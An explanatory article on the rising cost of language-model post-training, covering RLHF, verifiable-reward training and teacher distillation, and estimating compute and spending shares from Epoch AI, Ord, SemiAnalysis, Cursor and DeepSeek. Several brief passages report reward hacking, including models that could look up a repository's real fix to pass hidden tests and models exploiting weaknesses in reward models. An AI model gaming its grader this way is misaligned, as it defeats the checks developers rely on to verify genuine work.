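# The rising cost of post-training, the limits of human feedback, and the case for AI-assisted supervision

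## What is post-training, and what does it cost money to do?

Post-training is all the training that shapes an AI model's behaviour and skills after it has learned to predict text. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both, and in recent years has also made models considerably better at mathematics, programming and using software tools.

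Post-training used to be the cheap stage of building a model. Developers spent nearly all their computing budget on pre-training, then paid people to write and rate sample answers. Since then, the computing cost of post-training has risen, and developers have handed much of the human work to other models. People often conflate two arguments for this change. The first is that human labels are expensive. The second is that they can be wrong, particularly when the person rating an answer knows less about the subject than the model that wrote it. Researchers study this second problem in a field called scalable oversight. The two arguments need separate treatment because making labels cheaper does not make them more accurate.

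### From predicting text to answering questions

The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) that developers typically pre-train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and gather 10 to 20 times more text than they use. People wrote most of that text for their own reasons, and nobody has to label it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

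Pretraining produces a base model. Lambert prompts one with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on that base, also names Bush, but it adds only the dates of his two terms and stops.

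The first step in post-training is supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is the classic account of it, and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts. Some of the prompts were submitted by customers, and the contractors made up the rest. The training itself is almost the same as pre-training. It still raises the probability of the next token, but the tokens now come from the contractors' answers.

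Demonstrations are slow to write, and each one shows the model a single good answer but not how much worse the alternatives are. The next step uses comparisons, because it's usually easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between answers.

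The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking is an economical thing to collect, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, each with a winner. A judgment of which answer in a pair is better is a preference label. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r, and the training program fits those numbers to the labels with this formula:

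P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. Answer A describes two astronauts who walked around and came home safely, and answer B describes a spacecraft descending to collect samples. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to an 82% chance that a person prefers A. If the contractor did choose A, the training error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is about 0.2. If the contractor had chosen B, the error would have been about 1.7, and the training program would have changed the scores much more, moving them towards each other. Adding ten points to every answer's score would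 leave the probabilities unchanged because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human demonstrations.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model being trained towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels for this stage. RLHF saves on human labelling because, once people have labelled enough pairs, the reward model can score as many new answers as the developer wants.

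It's also the weak point. The reward model has learned from answers of the sort that the starting model writes, and its scores for very different text may mean little. A model under training can drift into such text and collect high scores for answers that no person would like. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is reward hacking. To hold the drift in check, developers subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the model maximises is

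r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If each token in a 300-token answer has become 10% more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 29. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 2.9, which more than cancels a reward of 2.0. Small shifts across many tokens can therefore add up to a large penalty, so an answer needs a substantially higher score to justify moving far from the starting model.

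The method worked well and took little compute compared with pre-training. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The largest InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.

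Results like this encouraged the view that post-training only changes a model's manner, and that nearly all its knowledge comes from pre-training. Lambert still leans towards the view that the base model sets a ceiling and post-training mostly draws out what is already there. If post-training did nothing more, there would be little reason to spend heavily on it. But when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, its chart showed performance rising with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Lambert treats it as an open question whether such training teaches new abilities or just elicits more of the old ones. Either way, because the gains are logarithmic, each equal step of improvement multiplies the bill.

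### Learning from tests

The reinforcement learning behind o1's successors mostly gets its scores from automatic checks instead of a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against unit tests. The test, program or model that produces the score is called the grader, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of that project, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that it left a neural reward model out of the first version because its researchers had found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

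Suppose the task is to write a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings, and the model makes eight attempts. Two pass all the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, subtracts the group's average score of 0.25 from each score, which gives 0.75 for each passing attempt and -0.25 for each failing one. Many versions then divide these values by the spread of the scores. The training program makes the tokens of the two successes more probable and those of the six failures less probable. The training signal comes only from comparing the model's own attempts, without an example of a good solution.

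Now suppose all eight pass. The average is 1, and every rollout scores exactly the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens if all eight fail. In either case, the developer has paid to generate eight solutions and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often enough that engineers design around it. In the experiments of *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the runs with finer-grained scores replaced any group whose eight rollouts all scored the same, while the pass-or-fail comparison run kept such groups to show the stall in learning. A task is therefore useful only to a model that sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so as the model improves, somebody has to supply harder tasks.

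For anything beyond a self-contained puzzle, the model also needs an RL environment, a simulated setting in which it attempts tasks and has its attempts scored. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes one for software repair. The model gets a copy of a real code repository with a known bug and may take up to 200 turns to read files, run commands and write a fix. A grader then runs tests that the model can't see and returns 1 or 0. The repository's later history contained the real fix, so a model could look up the answer and pass every test. To prevent this, NVIDIA's engineers had to delete that history and block the commands that could fetch it back over the network. An automatic check verifies only that the tests passed, not how the model passed them, which leaves plenty of room for reward hacking.

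Many tasks have no test that can check an answer. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, which a model uses to grade the answer. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a small fixed model decides yes or no on each criterion separately, and the weighted total becomes the reward. This is AI feedback, because a model gives a score that a person might have given, and the score is only as reliable as that model.

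### What a recipe looks like in 2026

NVIDIA published the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* recipe in unusual detail, which also makes it easy to see how much practice has changed since InstructGPT. Pre-training used 20 trillion tokens. Almost every step after that has the same name as in 2022 but now involves different work.

Supervised fine-tuning still uses demonstrations, but other models wrote most of them. DeepSeek's models produced about 3.7 million worked answers to mathematics problems, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced 3.5 million solutions to programming problems. For chat, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai wrote several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. The Z.ai model then played the user to continue the conversation. People mostly contributed at earlier stages, by setting the programming contests and reporting the software bugs that became tasks, and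 by writing the strategies that the simulated user follows. NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on research questions hard enough to need 50 to 100 web searches each.

The next stage is RLVR, which trains the model in many environments at once. Each batch contains 8,192 rollouts, sixteen per task. The limit for each rollout is 48,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. Even at the lower limit, a batch can reach almost 400 million tokens, which the model has to generate before it can learn from them.

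The last stage has no counterpart in InstructGPT. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, in fields such as software engineering, web search and office work, and then merged their skills into one student. The student attempts a task, and the relevant teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student a signal at every token, whereas RLVR gives one score for a whole attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model scored 63.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 65.8% after RLVR and 71.7% after two rounds of this merging. NVIDIA still used RLHF to train the chat teacher, but it saw larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so it built a much bigger reward model.

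In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast that Lambert hosts, he traces the merging of specialists through several Chinese models of 2026 as well, though the report on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention it. He judges that almost all the standard parts of the 2022 recipe have been replaced: developers use few human demonstrations, and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks some human preference data is probably still used, but this is partly a guess, since the leading closed companies don't publish their recipes.

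### Where the money goes

The first cost is compute for the final training run, which produces the released model. The research group Epoch AI's definition of this run excludes the trial runs that developers use to reduce the risk of failure. The final run includes both pre-training and post-training, so its share of spending differs from post-training's share. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Ai2, took about 28 days on 224 chips. That is roughly 150,000 chip-hours, or $225,000 to $450,000 at rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

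Denain and Wu (2026) assume those rents in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which examines the second cost, compute for everything else in development. This includes experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, and it made up more than three quarters of R&D compute spending at the three companies they studied. They also point out that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because much of it is generating text. A dollar spent on it therefore buys fewer operations, and post-training can take a larger share of the money than of the computation. Recipes like NVIDIA's blur the line between the two kinds of compute, because the ten or so teachers are separate from the released model but necessary to produce it in its present form.

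The third cost is human data and environments. It includes payments for demonstrations, preference labels, rubrics and tasks, as well as the engineering that turns a task into something a model can attempt thousands of times without cheating.

The fourth cost is staff. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* put the total cost of post-training Meta's models at well under $1 million for the first LLaMA in early 2023, $10–20 million for Llama 2 later that year, and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024. These are rough guesses based mainly on data bills and headcount, which was about 200 people for Llama 3.1. Company accounts rarely give a finer breakdown. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, which relies on press reports, puts R&D compute at $4.1 billion and serving customers at $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion combines salaries with all other expenses, which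 would include any payments for human data.

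## How much of the training budget now goes to post-training?

Until late 2024, post-training used about 1% of the computation in a typical final training run. Since the end of 2025, published figures have ranged from about 10% to 85%, and much of that spread comes from what each company chose to count. The largest developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most of the evidence comes from smaller companies and outside estimates.

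### From a hundredth to a tenth

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning models arrived around September 2024. InstructGPT fits this pattern, since its post-training used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training.

Epoch AI argues that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It was also far cheaper. In its illustration, which uses round numbers for GPT-4.5, pre-training costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, so tripling post-training would add $4 million and tripling pre-training would add $400 million.

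Epoch AI also estimates, from limited data, that the new methods could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In the illustration, that means $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% even though the developer spends no more on it. A rising share can therefore mean that spending on pre-training has fallen.

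In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for its new model, Grok 4, as for Grok 3. The Information treated this as further evidence of a shift towards post-training. But we can't work out from this comparison what share of Grok 4's own training compute went to reinforcement learning. If pre-training compute was the same for both models, and reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took 1% as much compute as pre-training, the figure for Grok 4 would be 10%. If the Grok 3 figure was 10%, Grok 4 would have used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

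*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, or at least 9% of the two combined. The paper lists underinvestment in post-training as one of three reasons open models trailed closed ones on complex tasks. DeepSeek's own post-training used more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

Even this ratio is imprecise, because some of the training is hard to classify. DeepSeek started from an existing model and pre-trained it on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a less compute-intensive attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. It also trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model on their answers. The ratio depends on whether the extra tokens count as pre-training and whether the specialists count as post-training.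 Epoch AI raises a similar problem with synthetic data. If a large model writes training data for a small one, it's unclear whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's.

### Cursor's 85%

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool (since renamed Grok Build) and trains its own Composer coding models. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. The agency Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training had. This would be less impressive if the base model was small, because a small model takes little compute to pre-train.

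Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that its additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85% of the model's compute.

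If Moonshot's contribution was the same size both times, Cursor's own training grew from about 3 times the base model's compute to 5.7 times. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. This is one likely reason for the growth.

However, the 85% covers continued pre-training as well as post-training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued the pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code, and ended that phase with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the same two phases for Composer 2.5, and Cursor confirmed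 in its forum announcement that the newer model also went through continued pre-training.

Cursor's 85% includes both continued pre-training and reinforcement learning. In continued pre-training, the model is still learning to predict text, so that compute should be counted as pre-training. Post-training would account for 68% of the total if continued pre-training took a fifth of Cursor's compute, and 42.5% if it took half. Post-training has a majority only if continued pre-training took less than about 41% of Cursor's compute (setting aside any post-training within Moonshot's 15%).

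The improvement a model makes during reinforcement learning also depends partly on compute the developer used earlier, in pre-training. Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during it.

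Cursor is a poor guide to other developers for the simpler reason that Moonshot had already paid for the original pre-training, so Cursor could spend its whole budget on the training that came afterwards. A developer that starts from nothing has to pay for both stages. Cursor is now doing this with SpaceX's AI division, training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

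### What is known about the leading developers

Anthropic released figures about its training in December 2026, but they don't show what share of compute went to post-training. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A model's total could be below 10²⁶ whether post-training took 1% of its compute or 90%.

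Anthropic's chief science officer also published the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore can't be used to tell how much compute reinforcement learning took.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rises from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the firm's chart, in which the figures for the later quarters are projections. The total includes the compute the two companies use to serve customers. As a share of pre-training and post-training compute alone,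 post-training rises from 7% to 89%.

At the start of 2024, that is about 1 part post-training to 13 parts pre-training, whereas Epoch AI's ratio is 1 to 100. Epoch AI counts only the final run, while a breakdown of all of a company's compute would also include experiments and abandoned models, which probably explains the difference.

Lambert gives several reasons why reinforcement learning at the leading companies uses far more compute than smaller runs would suggest, including that tasks have become long. Microsoft AI timed a million rollouts from one day of production training. The median rollout lasted 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Using models as graders adds to the compute. OpenAI also put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the compute being monitored.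 Graders and monitors are not part of the released model, so companies might differ on whether to include them in their post-training figures.

| Date | Model or company | Published figure | Denominator | Post-training as a share of pre-training plus post-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 65 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pre-training | 1.8% | Ouyang and colleagues |
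| Until about September 2024 | Most language models | One hundredth | Pre-training compute | About 1% | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 10 times | Grok 3's reinforcement learning | Unknown | The Information |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Pre-training cost | Over 9% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | More than 1 times | Base model's pre-training compute | Over 50% | Digital Applied |
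| March 2026 | Composer 2 | About 75%, including continued pre-training | All compute behind the model, including Moonshot's | Unknown | eWeek |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85%, including continued pre-training | All compute behind the model, including Moonshot's | Unknown | Cursor |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI combined | 5% in early 2024, 55% in late 2026 | All compute, including serving customers | 7%, then 89% | Lambert |
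| December 2026 | Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ operations for both stages together | None | Unknown | 凤凰网 |

### Why a share of compute is not a share of cost

Developers rent or buy chips by the hour, and a chip does not perform the same amount of useful arithmetic in every hour. Denain and Wu convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

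A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its rollouts one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Long rollouts make this worse because the chip also has to store a growing record of the earlier tokens.

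Denain and Wu assume that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning uses 5–20%. A model might use 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, on chips that have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. At 30% utilisation, pre-training takes about 940,000 chip-hours and costs $1.9 million. At 15% utilisation, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours and costs $3.7 million, so post-training accounts for two thirds of the cost even though it uses only half of the computation.

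The same calculation works for any split. If s is post-training's share of the operations, and k is pre-training's utilisation divided by post-training's, then

post-training's share of the cost = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

In the example, k is 2 and s is 0.5. If k stayed at 2, post-training would account for half of the bill with only a third of the computation.

The result depends heavily on k, and Denain and Wu are inconsistent about it. They assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in the appendix that describes their simulation. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range, k is about 2.3 under the main text's assumptions and 7.2 under the appendix's. A developer that devoted 10% of its operations to reinforcement learning would spend about 20% of its money on it in the first case and 45% in the second.

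This conversion applies only to figures that count operations. DeepSeek's researchers compare a "computational budget" with a "cost", which could mean either operations or chip-hours. If they counted chip-hours, their 10% is already close to a share of spending. The same is true of the SemiAnalysis estimate if it measures chip-hours.

### The rest of the development budget

Denain and Wu could compare final runs with all R&D compute because two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their total R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Both had released most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the operations used to train each one and convert them into dollars. Companies pay for training some months before a release, so they matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for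 2024.

Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, and so to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

The margins of error are wide. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes experiments for those models. Z.ai's total covers only compute bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Experiments also leave chips idle between runs and after failures, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share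 of operations than of spending.

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit for most of that year's Claude models, would cost about $225 million at $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, or about $560 million if the whole run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation. Anthropic's chips and prices differ from these assumptions, so these estimates only indicate the scale.

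They do allow a rough check on the SemiAnalysis estimate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 55% of that went to post-training, the total would be over $5 billion in three months, about ten times the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run made up entirely of reinforcement learning. A few models far above the ceiling might explain part of the gap, since McCandlish was speaking of most Claude models, not all. Otherwise, either the estimate is too high for Anthropic or most of its post-training compute goes to work outside the final runs, such as experiments and unreleased models.

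Outsiders therefore know very little about post-training's share of all R&D compute. Let f be the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs, p post-training's share of those runs, and q its share of everything else. Post-training's share of the whole is then

fp + (1 − f)q

For OpenAI in 2024, f was about 0.096. If post-training had taken half the cost of the final runs, it would have contributed only 4.8 percentage points. The other 90.4 points depend on q, which OpenAI hasn't published, so on that assumption the total could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Including salaries and payments for human data, which R&D compute leaves out, would make the denominator larger still.

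Some of the missing spending may not fit clearly under either pre-training or post-training. For example, Cursor's researchers varied the continued pre-training of a small Qwen model to measure the effect on reinforcement learning, so their experiment involved both stages.

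## Will post-training overtake pre-training and stay ahead?

A few developers probably already spend more on post-training than on pre-training, but it is harder to say whether this will last. Developers increased post-training spending when it was so small that a tenfold increase barely changed their total costs. This is no longer true for the companies that have scaled it furthest.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

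OpenAI used to give each whole-number generation of GPT about 100 times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, the model just before it.

The change began with o1, which did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on mathematics and science questions. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI attributes this to a better algorithm rather than a large increase in training compute.

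The new reasoning methods needed only about a tenth of the pre-training, so OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a much cheaper run. It could also have applied those methods to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. A larger model takes longer to produce each rollout, the methods needed a lot of testing at each new scale, and good training tasks were slow to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Its overall spending on R&D compute was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

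Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, give a less flattering account. They report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and had problems with pre-training that it has since fixed. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from scaling up pre-training. If this is right, OpenAI relied on post-training partly because of its problems with pre-training. In both accounts the circumstances were temporary, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

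### The arithmetic of parity

According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI almost certainly used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and it released o3 only four months later. Suppose a developer kept up that pace, starting from the old ratio of 100 to 1. If pre-training stood still, two tenfold increases would close the gap in eight months. If pre-training also grew, it would take longer:

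months to parity = 4 × log(gap) / log(10 / g)

The gap is pre-training compute divided by post-training compute, and g is the factor by which pre-training compute grows every four months. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute grows about fourfold a year. If pre-training compute grew that fast, g would be about 1.6 and post-training compute would catch up in ten months.

The table follows the simpler case, with pre-training fixed at 100 units.

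| Post-training compute | Total compute | Growth in the total since the previous row | Post-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times | 99% |

The first two increases multiply post-training by 100 but don't quite double the total. The third multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer whose budget grows fourfold a year would need about 15 months to afford that, even if it spent the whole increase on post-training. Once post-training matches pre-training, it can't grow much faster than the budget as a whole. It also won't necessarily become the majority, because its share stays at half for as long as a developer grows both stages in line with the budget.

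By this arithmetic, post-training would have caught up with pre-training between May and July 2025, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, it showed a chart of the model's pre-training and reinforcement learning compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord reads the chart as suggesting that the two had become equal. The date fits the estimate, though a chart in a launch video is weak evidence.

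Most other developers were well behind. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity. DeepSeek disclosed a ratio of just over a tenth that December. Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% of pre-training compute, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably less than 5% when it launched. If SemiAnalysis's breakdown of company-wide compute is roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone far past parity. So the eight-month figure is a reasonable estimate of how fast a determined developer could reach parity, but the industry as a whole moved more slowly.

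The starting ratio is uncertain too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, based on 100,000 chip-hours. For R1, the model DeepSeek developed alongside it, Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 20%. At tenfold growth every four months, a developer would reach parity in just under six months from the lower figure or in under three from the higher.

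### How much a model can learn from one success or failure

Ord doubts that developers can keep scaling reinforcement learning for long. Part of his argument, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is based on how much information a model could learn, at most, from each token it processes.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events carry more information. If a model assigns equal probability to each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the next token carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits. Later in pre-training, the model can also use the earlier text to predict the next token, and Ord estimates that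 each token then carries about 3 bits.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail test, the model gets one result for a whole rollout. If it passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. At 100% it is zero, so a developer learns nothing from a group of eight rollouts that all pass.

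Ord then divides by the number of tokens in the rollout. Reasoning models of o1's generation used more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that a model uses a million tokens, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. These maximums are 30,000 times and 3 million times lower than the 3 bits per token of pre-training.

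These are upper limits, and Ord notes that a model may not learn everything available in either stage. Much of what pre-training offers is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about. Developers can get more out of each rollout by giving partial credit. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards as cheap but weak, but notes that using a model to score the intermediate steps adds the cost of running that model.

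The argument has another gap, because a constant handicap, however large, multiplies the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor and doesn't make each new gain harder than the last. For returns to fall faster than in pre-training, something has to get worse as training goes on, and rollout length is the obvious candidate. If average length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

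Ord suspects that relying more on reinforcement learning will lead to a loss of breadth. In pre-training, a model learns about thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind. Reinforcement learning can take it well past human level at a narrow task, but may do little for tasks it wasn't trained on.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

Ord's other evidence comes from two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, using 100 times as much compute to answer each question (inference compute) raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while in the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

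The training slope is therefore about half as steep. If 100-fold more inference compute raises the score by 60 points, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000-fold more compute, for the same gain. (Ord rounds the slope to exactly half. Using 33 points per hundredfold would give about 4,300-fold.) A later chart supports the estimate. From the earliest version of o1 to the finished o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

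Ord also finds that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts for a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. He sees the same gap between GPT-5 and o3. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support for the rule, because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers the tenfold increase from the gap itself.

Using a third as many tokens can still be worth a lot, because a developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time somebody uses the model. Suppose a company expects to spend $900 million on serving a model, and ten times as much reinforcement learning would give the same results with a third of the tokens. That would save $600 million. The extra training is a bargain if it raises the cost of reinforcement learning from $10 million to $100 million, but it loses money if the cost goes from $100 million to $1 billion.

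Ord uses inference compute to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By his rule, matching that gain would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He concluded in November 2025 that developers might get another jump or two in reasoning ability from scaling reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times further, after which further scaling would be too expensive.

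The millionfold figure is much less certain than the charts it is based on, because it comes from multiplying two rough exponents. If matching an increase in inference took 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 32,000-fold.

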